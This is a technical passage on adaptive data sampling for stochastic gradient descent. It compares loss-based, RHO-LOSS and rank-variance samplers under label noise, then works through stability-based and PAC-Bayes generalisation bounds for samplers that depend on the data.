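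*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) gives the exact rule for the last column of the table. If a share ε of the examples is mislabelled and the sampler draws in proportion to the score, mislabelled examples make up a share εx of the draws, where x is their mean score divided by the mean score of the whole data set. For the score 1 − p, x is 0.98/0.0673, or 14.6, so when 5% of the examples are mislabelled, they make up 73% of the draws.

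Adding the mean score to every example's score makes the sampling more even and lowers the 73% to 39%. But no amount of smoothing brings the share below 5% if x is above 1. In one test, Horváth and colleagues mislabelled the quarter of the examples with the largest gradients, and a gradient-norm sampler took 83% of its draws from them.

If mislabelled examples have the highest losses, sampling by a score that rises with the loss will select them most often. Paul and colleagues found that the highest-scoring examples become unnecessary as label noise increases, which suggests leaving them out. However, a fixed cutoff works only if we know roughly how many labels are wrong.

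### Subtracting the loss that training cannot remove

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues designed reducible holdout loss selection (RHO-LOSS) to skip wrong labels without a cutoff. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, start from the question of which example, if trained on next, would most improve predictions on a held-out set. Write D for the data used so far and D′ for the held-out set. Bayes' rule gives

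ln P(D′ | D, (x, y)) = ln P(D′ | D) + ln P(y | x, D, D′) − ln P(y | x, D).

Here P(D′ | ·) is the probability of the held-out labels given their inputs. The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate has the largest difference between the current model's loss and the loss of a model that has also learned from the held-out set. The second loss estimates the loss that would remain even after learning from other data.

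Suppose a model trained on the held-out set gives the easy example's label a probability of 0.99, the near-boundary example's 0.80 and the mislabelled example's 0.02. The reducible losses are 0, 0.37 (0.60 − 0.22, calculated before rounding) and 0, so the near-boundary example ranks first. If its input were inherently ambiguous, the held-out model would also give its label a probability of about 0.55, and its reducible loss would fall to about zero.

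The exact second model would need retraining after every step. RHO-LOSS instead trains one model, often much smaller than the main one, on the held-out set alone and stores its loss on every training example. At each step, the method draws a large batch uniformly, subtracts the stored losses from the current ones, and trains on the examples with the largest differences, typically the top tenth, without importance weights.

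These shortcuts change the ranking considerably. On handwritten digits, Mindermann and colleagues compared them with a version that retrained five networks to convergence after every step. The rank correlation with that version was 0.75 for a single network, 0.63 when the second model learned only from the held-out set, and 0.51 when that model was also smaller. The rankings differed partly because each version trained on different data.

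The subtraction is also sensitive to small changes in probability when both probabilities are small. If a weak second model gave the mislabelled example a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.02, its reducible loss would be 1.61, the highest of the three. In a test with 10% corrupted labels, however, RHO-LOSS avoided the corrupted examples even with a small second model, while selection by loss or gradient norm picked far more of them than uniform sampling did.

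Rare examples have a low reducible loss because the held-out set also contains few of them, which leaves the second model with a high loss on them. Mindermann and colleagues count this as an advantage, because rare examples matter less for average performance. But anyone who follows Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's argument and samples unevenly to learn rare cases has a reason to choose another score, or a held-out set with more rare examples.

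*No Train No Gain* (2023) lists the extra work: training the second model, running it once over the training set to store its losses, and doing more forward passes at every step. Several runs can share the first two. Without spare data, one can split the training set in half, train a small model on each half, and use each model to score the half it wasn't trained on. Newer methods described in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) keep the subtraction but replace the second model, for instance with one that is kept in sync with training.

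### Disagreement between networks

Another way to separate near-boundary examples from mislabelled ones is to train several networks briefly and compare them. In *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues consider the margin of one example across models trained on different random data sets. If this margin is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the expected exponential loss is exp(−μ + σ²/2). So an example can be difficult because its average margin is small or negative, or because its margin varies a lot between models.

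Horváth and colleagues use only the variation between networks. They rank all n examples by loss in each of K networks, divide the ranks by n so that the hardest example gets 1, and score each example by the variance of its ranks. A mislabelled example with ranks 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 has a variance of 0.00007. A near-boundary example with ranks 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has a variance of 0.027, about 400 times larger. Ranks work better than losses here because the large loss on a wrong label varies between networks even when the example stays near the top of the ranking.

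In one measurement, the mislabelled examples' mean score was 0.44 times the overall mean, so a sampler using this score would draw them less than half as often as uniform sampling. Three networks were enough in practice and added 2–4% to the training computation, but the theorem guaranteeing the separation would require at least several hundred for a data set the size of CIFAR. The score is also low for any example that all the networks find hard, so the sampler can draw rare but correctly labelled examples too seldom.

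### London's algorithm

To avoid rescoring all n examples before every draw, London's algorithm stores a weight q_i for each example and changes only the weights of examples that it draws. It takes a score f, an amplitude α ≥ 0 that sets how strongly the score counts, and a decay τ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old weight survives. (Both letters meant something else for CVaR.)

1. Set every weight q_i to 1, so that the first draw is uniform.
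2. Draw example i_t with probability q_i/Σ q_j.
3. Take an SGD step on that example, which gives the updated model h_t.
4. Replace the example's weight with q^τ · exp(α f(z_{i_t}, h_t)).
5. Repeat from step 2 until T updates are complete, then return h_T.

Step 3 can use any update rule, including those that adapt the step size. Step 4 scores the example with the updated model, which strictly requires a second forward pass. Reusing the prediction from just before the update avoids that pass and makes the score only one step out of date.

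The formula in step 4 comes from an optimisation problem. London looks for the next sampling distribution Q that maximises

Σ Q(i) f(z_i, h_t) − (1/α) KL(Q‖R),

where the reference distribution R has probabilities proportional to q_i^τ. The first term rewards drawing high-scoring examples, and the second penalises moving away from R. At τ = 1, R is the current distribution. At τ = 0 it is uniform, and values in between pull the sampler back towards uniform sampling.

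To solve the problem, add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to Q(i) to zero:

f_i − (1/α)(ln(Q(i)/R(i)) + 1) − λ = 0.

Rearranging gives Q(i) = R(i) exp(αf_i) · exp(−1 − αλ). The last factor is the same for every example, so Q(i) is proportional to q_i^τ exp(αf_i), as in step 4.

If the reference distribution over four examples is uniform, α = 0.2, and the first example has a score of 1 while the others have 0, the solution assigns probability 0.289 to the first example and 0.237 to each of the others. The objective is 0.269, compared with 0.25 for uniform sampling. Drawing the first example every time would give an expected score of 1, but the penalty would be ln 4/0.2, or about 6.9.

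The exact solution changes all n weights at every step, whereas the algorithm changes only the weight of the example it has just drawn. This makes the algorithm practical, but it also means that a score decays only when its example is drawn, not at every step. With τ = 0.9, a score would lose most of its influence within about 20 steps under the exact solution. Under the algorithm, this takes about 20 draws of the same example, which can require many passes through the data.

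### When 5% of examples stay misclassified

Let the score be the zero-one error, with α = 0.2 and τ = 0.9, and suppose that the model always misclassifies 5% of the examples and gets the rest right. Each draw of a misclassified example changes its log-weight from ln q to 0.9 ln q + 0.2. After k draws, the log-weight is

ln q = 0.2(1 + 0.9 + ... + 0.9^(k−1)) = 2(1 − 0.9^k).

It approaches 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the weight settles near e², or 7.4. Correctly classified examples have a score of 0 and keep a weight of 1. The misclassified examples therefore receive

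0.05 · 7.39/(0.05 · 7.39 + 0.95) = 28%

of the draws. Each comes up 5.6 times as often as under uniform sampling, and every other example 0.76 times as often. This departure from uniform sampling costs about 0.28 nats of KL divergence per draw.

The misclassified group's share rises slowly, so a short run never gets close to 28%. A misclassified example's weight is 1.2 after one draw, 3.7 after ten and 6.1 after 22. With 1,000 examples, an average misclassified example needs about 5,600 steps to be drawn ten times, and the group's share is then only 16%. Reaching 22 draws takes about 8,600 steps, the equivalent of nearly nine passes through the data.

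The limit depends exponentially on α/(1 − τ), so α and τ need to be tuned together. Raising τ from 0.9 to 0.95 squares the final weight, bringing it to 55, and increases the share from 28% to 74%.

Bounding the score also matters because it limits how often mislabelled examples are drawn. With 1 − p as the score and the 1,000 examples from the table, mislabelled examples settle at a weight of 7.1 and take 26% of the draws. Near-boundary examples reach a weight of 2.5 and take 3.6% of the draws instead of 2%. With the loss as the score, the final weight would be p^(−2), or 2,500 for a label probability of 0.02, and the mislabelled examples would take 99% of the draws. With the zero-one error as the score, correctly classified near-boundary examples would be drawn less often than under uniform sampling, so this score is better suited to correcting errors than to increasing margins.

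### Drawing from a tree

Drawing one of n examples with unequal weights by adding up the weights one by one takes time proportional to n. The alias method, a standard alternative, draws in constant time from a fixed distribution, but changing a single weight means rebuilding much of its table. London uses a binary tree, which makes both drawing an example and changing a weight fast.

Each leaf holds one example's weight, and every other node holds the sum of its two children. For weights 1, 1, 6 and 2, the root holds 10, its left child 2 and its right child 8. To draw an example, the sampler starts at the root and picks a child with probability proportional to the number that child holds, until it reaches a leaf. It reaches the third example by going right with probability 8/10 and then left with probability 6/8, which gives 6/10, the example's share of the total weight. If the third weight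 later falls from 6 to 4, the sampler subtracts 2 from that leaf, its parent and the root.

Both operations follow a single path through the tree, so they take O(log n) time. The path has 16 steps for 50,000 examples and 20 for a million, and following it takes negligible time compared with a pass through a neural network. The tree uses memory proportional to n.

For each mini-batch, London draws several examples independently from the same distribution, then updates the weight of each distinct example once, even if it was drawn more than once. Repeats matter mainly for small data sets. With 1,000 examples and batches of 100, an example at the 7.4 plateau is drawn 0.56 times per batch on average but appears in only 43% of batches, so its weight changes more slowly than it would with one update per draw. With 50,000 examples, repeats within a batch are rare.

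### Stale scores

Training on other examples also changes the model, so an example's score can change while its sampling weight stays the same. Suppose an example at the 7.4 plateau becomes correctly classified after the model has trained on similar ones. Its weight stays at 7.4 until the sampler draws it again, which takes about 179 steps on average with 1,000 examples. That draw lowers the weight only to 7.4^0.9, or 6.0. Halving the weight takes four draws, or nearly 1,000 steps.

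The opposite error lasts longer, because an example with a weight of 1 that the model has started to misclassify is not drawn again for about 1,320 steps. London's method limits the effect because scores between 0 and 1 keep every weight between 1 and 7.4. No example's probability can fall below about 1/7.4 of its uniform value, so the sampler cannot stop drawing part of the data, as happens in Menickelly's example.

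One can also recompute some of the scores between draws. *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks* (2015) ranks examples by their latest known loss and periodically recomputes the losses of the highest-ranked ones. This finds high-ranked examples whose loss has fallen, but misses low-ranked examples that have become hard. Katharopoulos and Fleuret's 2017 method instead uses a small recurrent network to predict each example's current loss from its label and up to ten earlier losses.

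Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, measured the effect of stale scores while fine-tuning language models. Their scores measure how well an example's gradient matches that of a target task, rather than how difficult the example is, but they go out of date for the same reason. Rankings based on example gradients from 40 steps earlier had rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 with fresh rankings, but their top tenth missed 10–22% of the examples that fresh scores would have selected. A high overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that a sampler is favouring the right examples.

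Recomputing the gradients of the top 30% recovered the correct top tenth in every setting and cut the time for this stage by a factor of about 3.5. The new scores can also be compared with the old ones without computing any more gradients, and if they disagree strongly, more of the data should be rescored.

### Stored scores or a fresh candidate batch

Salaün and colleagues also store a score for each example, but draw in proportion to the score itself and use importance weights. The first epoch is uniform and provides the initial scores. After that, each time the sampler draws an example, it replaces the stored score with

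a · (old score) + (1 − a) · ‖s − y‖,

where a is between 0 and 0.3. The new value comes from the forward pass that training needs anyway. At the end of each epoch, the method adds a small constant to every score so that no example disappears for good.

This sampler reacts much faster than London's. If ‖s − y‖ drops from 1.39 to 0.014, one draw lowers the stored score to 0.43 with a = 0.3, or to 0.014 with a = 0. However, a low score can take longer to be updated. In the collection of 1,000 examples above, ignoring the added constant, an easy example comes up about once in 6,700 draws. If it has become hard in the meantime, its next gradient is large and gets an importance weight of 6.7.

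The alternative is to score a new set of candidates at every step. Katharopoulos and Fleuret draw B examples uniformly, run a forward pass on all of them, and then draw a training batch of b from them with probabilities g_i proportional to ‖s − y‖. The importance weight is 1/(B g_i). The scores are never out of date, and the method doesn't need to store information from earlier draws.

Scoring candidates requires extra forward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, an ordinary step on b examples takes 3b units of time, and a step that first scores B candidates takes B + 3b. With B = 640 and b = 128, that is 1,024 units instead of 384, or 2.7 times as long. Rescoring is therefore certain to save time only if it reduces the variance as much as a uniform batch 2.7 times larger would. Katharopoulos and Fleuret estimate the equivalent increase in batch size as B Σ g_i²,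 which is the mean squared score divided by the square of the mean score. They start with uniform batches, which provide the estimate without extra forward passes, and switch to rescoring once the estimate passes a threshold. RHO-LOSS has no such switch and scores ten candidates for every one it trains on, which adds about 3.3 times the time of an ordinary step unless other machines do the scoring in parallel.

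The number of candidates also limits how much the sampler can favour near-boundary examples. If 2% of the data lies near the boundary, 640 candidates contain about 13 such examples. Filling half of a batch of 128 with them means using each one about five times, whereas a sampler with stored scores can choose from all the near-boundary examples in the data set.

Storing scores therefore takes less computation when training passes over the same data many times. Stored scores are of little use when each example appears only once, as in a data stream. Random augmentation, which crops or flips each image differently on every visit, also makes them less useful because the stored score belongs to an older version of the image. To compare their method with samplers that store scores, Katharopoulos and Fleuret had to generate 1.5 million fixed variants of the images in each data set beforehand.

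## Proving a generalisation bound when the sampler depends on the data

Every adaptive sampler described so far uses the training data to choose the next example. The usual generalisation proof for SGD takes only a few lines when sampling is uniform, but it doesn't apply when the choice depends on the data.

### Two runs on neighbouring data sets

The proof comes from *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015). An algorithm is β-uniformly stable if, for every data set S and every copy S′ with one example replaced, the expected losses of the models trained on S and S′ differ by at most β on every test example. The expectation is over the random index sequence.

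Stability limits the expected generalisation gap. If we replace the training example z_i with a new example z′ from the same source and retrain, the retrained model's loss on z′ has the same expected value as the original model's loss on z_i. By stability, retraining changes the expected loss on z′ by at most β. The original model's expected losses on z′ and z_i therefore differ by at most β, which bounds the expected gap by β.

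To find β for SGD, Hardt and colleagues run it on S and S′ with the same index sequence and track the distance between the two sets of parameters. Suppose every gradient has length at most λ, and the loss changes by at most λ times the distance the parameters move. Suppose the objective F is convex for each example and has a smoothness constant of at most L_max, and no step size exceeds 2/L_max.

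If step t uses an example that S and S′ share, the two runs don't move further apart. For a quadratic with curvature a, for instance, the step multiplies their distance by |1 − η_t a|, which is at most 1. If the step uses the replaced example, the runs follow different gradients and can move apart by up to 2η_t λ. Uniform sampling draws that example with probability 1/n, so the expected distance after T steps is at most (2λ/n) Σ η_t, and

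β ≤ (2λ²/n) Σ η_t.

In the example with the numbers 2, 4 and 9 and a step size of one half, replacing the 9 with a 5 moves the endpoint of the index sequence (1, 2, 3) from 5.75 to 3.75. The endpoint of (3, 2, 1) moves less, from 3.125 to 2.625, because each later step halves the difference. The average difference over all 27 sequences is 1.17.

That halving is typical of strongly convex objectives. With a constant step size of at most 1/L_max and curvature of at least μ, β is at most 2λ²/(μn) however long training lasts. For objectives that are only convex, β grows with the sum of the step sizes. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, list a lower bound of the same order, so the upper bound is tight up to a constant factor. They also find that rounding the parameters to a fixed grid after every step can raise the order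 from T/n to T²/n in two or more dimensions, because rounding can push nearby runs apart.

### Where the proof fails

Uneven sampling does not weaken the bound on the expected gap if the probabilities p_i are fixed before the data are seen and the updates use no importance weights. Replacing example i then moves the runs apart by at most 2λp_i Σ η_t on average. The swap argument averages over all i, and the p_i average 1/n, so the bound is the same as for uniform sampling.

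The problem starts when the sampling probabilities depend on the data. In the three-number example at h = 0, a loss-proportional sampler picks the third number on its first draw with probability 0.80 if that number is 9 and 0.56 if it is 5. The two runs therefore draw from different distributions and can't always share a sequence of indices. No matter how we pair their random choices, their first indices differ at least 24% of the time.

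With 1,000 examples, the effect is smaller but still matters. If 20 near-boundary points share half the draws and an easy point replaces one of them, the two runs must use different examples in at least 2.5% of steps, even if no other example changes group. The bound on the distance between the runs is then about 25 times as large as under uniform sampling.

As the models diverge, the scores of the other examples change too. If the score is the zero-one error, a tiny difference in parameters can change it from 0 to 1. A proof might control this feedback for one particular sampler, but no proof can control it for every sampler. For example, a sampler could try a huge number of index sequences and keep the one whose model has the lowest training error. That error would be low partly by chance, so a bound that covers this sampler has to include a penalty.

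### London's repair

London proves stability only for uniform sampling and then transfers the result to other samplers, which avoids comparing two adaptive runs. The transfer works because, without importance weights, a given data set and index sequence always produce the same model, so an adaptive sampler changes only how likely each sequence is.

Write Gap(S, θ) for the generalisation gap after training on S with index sequence θ, and Gap(S, Q) for its average over sequences drawn from Q. The transfer from the uniform prior P to the posterior Q uses the change-of-measure inequality, which London attributes to Donsker and Varadhan. For any function φ of the index sequence,

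E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^φ].

To prove it, define a new distribution P*(θ) = P(θ)e^{φ(θ)}/E_P[e^φ]. Its divergence from Q is

KL(Q‖P*) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[φ] + ln E_P[e^φ].

A KL divergence is never negative, and rearranging gives the inequality.

In the earlier example with four outcomes, P is uniform, Q is (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8) and the divergence is 0.17 nats. If φ is 1 for the first outcome and 0 for the others, its average under Q is 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.17 + ln((e + 3)/4), or 0.53, so the inequality holds.

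Now let φ be ε · Gap(S, θ) for some ε > 0, and divide by ε:

Gap(S, Q) ≤ (1/ε)(KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^{ε Gap(S, θ)}]).

The second term depends on the data and the prior, but not on Q. Since E_P[e^{ε Gap(S, θ)}] is non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ over data sets, it is at most 1/δ times its average over data sets. For any data set where this is true, the bound holds for every Q at once, including one chosen after studying the data.

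Most PAC-Bayes bounds place the prior and posterior on the model's parameters. According to *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026), this makes the KL divergence essentially intractable for SGD on deep networks. The approach here places them on index sequences instead, so the KL divergence depends only on the probabilities that the sampler computes.

### What the prior has to satisfy

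It remains to bound the average of e^{ε Gap(S, θ)} over data sets and uniform index sequences. This requires a second kind of stability besides the one β measures. Let κ be the most that the loss on any example can change when one index in the sequence changes and the data stay the same. London calls this hyperparameter stability.

The proof reveals the n examples one at a time, then the T indices, and tracks the expected gap. Replacing one example changes the risk by at most β and the empirical risk by at most β + M/n, where the loss lies between 0 and M. The expected gap therefore changes by at most 2β + M/n. Changing one index alters it by at most 2κ. Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the exponential average of a variable with a limited range, then gives

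E[e^{ε Gap(S, θ)}] ≤ exp(εβ + (ε²/8)((M + 2nβ)²/n + 4Tκ²)).

This step requires the indices to be independent of the data and of each other, which is true under the prior. The best ε depends on the divergence, and so on Q. London proves the bound for a whole grid of values, each twice the one before, and divides δ among them. The result is his Theorem 2. With probability at least 1 − δ over data sets, every posterior Q satisfies

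Gap(S, Q) ≤ β + √(2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ)) · ((M + 2nβ)²/n + 4Tκ²)).

The loss must be bounded, which rules out cross-entropy without a cap. To calculate β and κ, London also assumes that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the loss. The zero-one error violates this assumption because it jumps at the decision boundary. A linear classifier with bounded inputs can use a ramp loss instead, which falls from 1 to 0 as the score rises from 0 to 1. The ramp loss is never smaller than the zero-one error, so a bound on its risk also bounds the error rate.

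The indices must be independent under the prior. Uniform sampling with replacement meets this condition, but shuffling the data before each pass, as training code often does, makes each draw depend on the earlier ones. Hardt and colleagues' own results cover both methods.

The bound shrinks as n grows only if β is of order 1/n and κ is of order 1/√(nT), up to logarithmic factors. If β were of order 1/√n, the term (M + 2nβ)²/n would stay of constant order as n grew.

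### Corollary 1 and the role of strong convexity

London meets both conditions for strongly convex objectives by using the step size η_t = 1/(μt + L_max). Changing the index at step k moves the parameters by at most 2λη_k, and each later step t multiplies this difference by at most 1 − μη_t. An earlier change can move the parameters further, but more steps follow to shrink the difference. These two effects cancel exactly in the bound, so the final difference is at most 2λ/(μT + L_max) for every k.

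This gives κ ≤ 2λ²/(μT), while β ≤ 2λ²/(μn) as before. Substituting them into Theorem 2 gives Corollary 1:

Gap(S, Q) ≤ 2λ²/(μn) + √(2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ)) · ((M + 4λ²/μ)²/n + 16λ⁴/(μ²T))).

With uniform sampling, the divergence is zero, and the bound is of order 1/√n if T grows in proportion to n. An adaptive sampler keeps this order, up to logarithmic factors, only if its total divergence over the run grows no faster than a power of ln n.

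Without strong convexity, the argument fails because nothing shrinks the effect of a changed index. With a constant step size η, κ can be as large as 2λ²η. Common settings for convex problems are T = n and η = 1/√T. The value of 4Tκ² can then be as large as 16λ⁴, which doesn't decrease with more data.

The assumptions of Corollary 1 also conflict unless the parameters stay in a bounded region, because a strongly convex function has arbitrarily large gradients far from its minimum. Hardt and colleagues avoid this by projecting the parameters back into a bounded region after every step. Strong convexity often comes from an L2 penalty on the parameters, in which case μ is the strength of the penalty, and a very weak penalty makes 4λ²/μ very large. If μ shrinks as 1/√n, a rate often recommended in theory for regularised problems, the bound no longer improves with more data.

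### A guarantee for one run

Theorem 2 limits the gap averaged over all the sequences that the sampler might produce, but a user normally trains once. London's Theorem 3 covers a single run. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the data and the index sequence,

Gap(S, θ) ≤ β + κ√(2T ln(2/δ)) + √(2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(4/δ)) · ((M + 2nβ)²/n + 4Tκ²)).

The new term limits how far one run can lie above the average. It comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which requires Q to draw the indices independently once the data are known. A sampler can meet this requirement by scoring the difficulty of every example before training and using those scores to fix the probabilities for each step. But a sampler that updates its scores after each draw does not meet it, which rules out London's own adaptive algorithm.

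A single-run bound for such samplers does follow from his calculation under the prior, although he does not state it. Choose ε before seeing the data, and multiply e^{ε Gap(S, θ)} by P(θ)/Q(θ). The average of this product over sequences drawn from Q is at most the average of e^{ε Gap(S, θ)} under P. Applying Markov's inequality to the data and the sequence together shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

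Gap(S, θ) ≤ β + (1/ε)(Σ ln(n Q_t(i_t)) + ln(1/δ)) + (ε/8)((M + 2nβ)²/n + 4Tκ²).

Here Q_t(i_t) is the probability that the sampler assigned to example i_t just before drawing it at step t. The sum replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of the sum over runs. Training code can record the sum with one addition per draw. The draws need not be independent, but the prior must still satisfy both stability conditions for the bound to hold.

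### The most-drawn example

The authors of the 2025 paper on adaptive sampling for pairs had already removed the need for strong convexity. Zhou, Lei and Kabán (2023), in *Toward Better PAC-Bayes Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, fix the index sequence first and ask how much the loss can change when one example changes. Call the answer β_θ. For a smooth convex objective and a constant step size,

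β_θ = 2λ²η · N_max,

where N_max is how often the most-drawn example appears in θ. Each draw of the replaced example can move the runs apart by 2λη, and in the worst case the replaced example is the one that training used most.

In 1,000 uniform draws from 1,000 examples, each example comes up once on average, but N_max is usually five or six. The sampler that favours 20 near-boundary points draws each of them about 25 times. Zhou and colleagues need to control β_θ only under the uniform prior, because the KL divergence accounts for the sampler's departure from uniform sampling.

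Their condition, sub-exponential stability, says that sequences with a large β_θ must be rare under the prior. For every δ up to 1/n, with probability at least 1 − δ over sequences drawn from P,

β_θ ≤ E_P[β_θ] + c ln(1/δ).

For smooth convex SGD with a constant step size, c is 4λ²η(1 + √(T/n)). The condition replaces hyperparameter stability. Once θ is fixed, the model is a deterministic function of the data, so a sharp concentration result by Bousquet and colleagues limits its gap without any comparison between sequences. Averaging over the prior and changing the measure then gives

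Gap(S, Q) ≲ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) · max{E_P[β_θ] ln² n, M/√n},

where ≲ hides a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. This form requires c to be at most of the order of E_P[β_θ]. For smooth convex SGD with T of order n and η of order 1/√T, the second factor is of order 1/√n, apart from logarithms. London's Theorem 2 does not shrink at all in this setting.

The objective doesn't need to be smooth either. The absolute error |h − z|, for example, has a gradient that jumps from −1 to 1 at z. Two models just on either side of z step in opposite directions, pass each other and end up almost 2η apart, even though both runs used the same example. This separation adds a term of order √T to N_max. Zhou and colleagues keep the second factor of the bound at 1/√n by taking about n² much smaller steps, of order T^(−3/4).

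The drawback is that the new bound grows linearly with the divergence instead of with its square root. When London's conditions hold, his bound is of order √(KL/n), while the new one is of order KL/√n, so his is tighter whenever the divergence is more than a modest constant. The new bound is useful only if the divergence over the whole run is well below √n nats, compared with n nats for London's.

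Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that London's bound is better when the divergence reaches order n, but call this case unlikely. This case is quite ordinary for an adaptive sampler. Giving half the draws to 20 of 1,000 points adds 1.27 nats of divergence per draw, so the total exceeds n nats after one pass of n draws. With n² draws, as in the non-smooth case, an average of only 1/n nats per draw is enough to reach n nats.

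### Losses on pairs of examples

Some tasks define the loss on two examples at a time. For example, a ranking model should score a relevant document above an irrelevant one, and a face-verification model should place two photographs of the same person close together. With 1,000 examples there are 999,000 ordered pairs, and each example appears in 1,998 of them. The pair losses depend on one another because they share examples, so proofs that assume independent losses do not apply.

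In 2025, Zhou and colleagues extended their approach to this case. The empirical risk is now the average over all pairs, and each SGD step draws one pair. Under uniform sampling, a given example belongs to the drawn pair with probability 2/n, so the stability terms keep the same order as before. A concentration result for averages over pairs replaces the one for single examples, and the bound is

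Gap(S, Q) ≲ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) · max{c_1 ln n + c_2 ln² n, M/√n}.

For smooth convex objectives, c_1 is 4λ²ηT/n and c_2 is 4λ²η(1 + 2√(T/n)). Zhou and colleagues also prove a version for min-max problems, such as training a model to withstand deliberately misleading inputs.

They leave out the importance weight, which they identify as the main obstacle to analysing adaptive samplers because it depends on the training data. London's stability results also cover only unweighted steps. With importance weights, replacing one example can change the size of the steps on all the others, even if the runs on the original and modified datasets share a uniform index sequence. Samplers that use these weights to correct for uneven sampling therefore need a separate stability proof.

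### A term that is not always negligible

The proof for pairs has a gap that matters for strongly adaptive samplers. It sets aside the sequences with an unusually large β_θ, which have a total probability of at most 1/n under the prior. But a large β_θ means that one example comes up unusually often, and an adaptive sampler can make such sequences common. To account for them, the proof adds

M n^(−5/6) (E_P[(Q/P)⁶])^(1/6)

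to the bound, and then drops this term as negligible.

The expectation E_P[(Q/P)⁶] equals E_Q[(Q/P)⁵], which is at least e^{5 KL(Q‖P)} by Jensen's inequality. The dropped term is therefore at least M(e^{KL(Q‖P)}/n)^(5/6). If the divergence exceeds ln n, the term exceeds M, the largest possible gap. For 1,000 examples, ln n is 6.9 nats, and the divergence for the sampler that favours 20 points passes this on the sixth draw.

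The proof therefore supports the stated bound only for samplers that stay very close to uniform over the whole run. This step comes from the 2023 paper, so the same caution probably applies there. Setting aside a smaller set of sequences should repair the argument, but the stability term would then also grow with a measure of how far the sampler is from uniform. London's Theorem 2 does not have this problem, because his proof sets no sequences aside.

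### Neural networks and other non-convex objectives

For a non-convex objective, two runs can move apart even when they use the same example, because each shared step can multiply their distance by 1 + η_t L_max. As Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, the total growth over T steps is about exp(L_max Σ η_t). To keep this growth at most polynomial in T, stability proofs usually require step sizes of order 1/t.

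Hardt and colleagues also use the fact that the runs are identical until they first draw the replaced example. Under uniform sampling this takes n steps on average, by which time the step size has become small. For step sizes of at most c/t and a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that β is of order

T^(1 − 1/(cL_max + 1))/n.

An adaptive sampler can shorten this grace period. If it draws a near-boundary example with probability 1/40, the example first appears after 40 steps on average instead of 1,000, when the step size is 25 times larger than at step 1,000.

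London's Theorem 1 allows such objectives because it doesn't require hyperparameter stability. It also uses a weaker kind of data stability, called pointwise hypothesis stability. Here β limits only the average change in the loss on the replaced example itself, where the average is over data sets, replacements and uniform index sequences. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

Gap(S, Q) ≤ √(((χ²(Q‖P) + 1)/δ) · (2M²/n + 12Mβ)).

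The chi-squared divergence χ²(Q‖P) is E_P[(Q/P)²] − 1. The change of measure is now the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_Q[Gap] = E_P[(Q/P) · Gap] ≤ √(E_P[(Q/P)²] · E_P[Gap²]),

and pointwise hypothesis stability limits the average of the squared gap.

The bound is much weaker than Theorem 2. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.05% makes it ten times larger, whereas Theorem 2 depends on δ only through a logarithm. Uneven sampling also loosens this bound much more. Over independent draws, the KL divergence adds but χ² + 1 multiplies, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps if the sampler uses the same uneven distribution at every step.

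For averages over data sets, Zhou and colleagues improve the stability part by replacing 12Mβ with 16E_P[β_θ²]. For smooth convex objectives with T of order n and η of order 1/√T, this changes the rate from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2), but the chi-squared factor remains.

Better stability estimates can also tighten the bound. Kuzborskij and Lampert showed in 2018 that β can depend on the risk of the starting model, so training from a good model gives a smaller bound. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes this as part of a move away from worst-case data sets. London adapts Kuzborskij and Lampert's convex result, in which β is proportional to the square root of the starting risk, and points to their non-convex result as another option for Theorem 1.

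Ma and colleagues prove stability with more realistic step sizes, of order 1/√t rather than 1/t. In their test with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the larger steps trained the network faster and gave better accuracy. The proof covers certain homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number only rescales the output, so the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weight vector. As the vector's length changes during training, steps of order 1/√t can change its direction by only about 1/t.

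Their result assumes uniform sampling, noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half the lowest achievable risk. The last condition excludes networks that fit every training example, and achieving that fit is often the aim of sampling hard examples. But the proof compares two runs under uniform sampling, so its stability estimate could probably be adapted for Theorem 1.

In *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) use information theory to analyse an imaginary copy of SGD with Gaussian noise added to its parameters. The noise limits how much the parameters can reveal about any one example, and a second term in the bound measures how much the noise changes the loss. With the best amount of noise, the bound on the expected generalisation gap is of order n^(−2/3) for bounded losses and n training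 examples. The calculation assumes that a given example belongs to a batch of size b with probability b/n, which is false for an adaptive sampler.

Other recent work extends stability to more algorithms. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) covers deep networks trained with a method that uses curvature as well as gradients. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) applies stability to a whole set of parameters, and its definition covers SGD on non-convex losses. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds on the generalisation gap for uniformly stable algorithms with bounded losses. At a fixed confidence level, one term in these bounds remains of order 1/√n however stable the algorithm is, so uniform stability alone can't give a faster rate.

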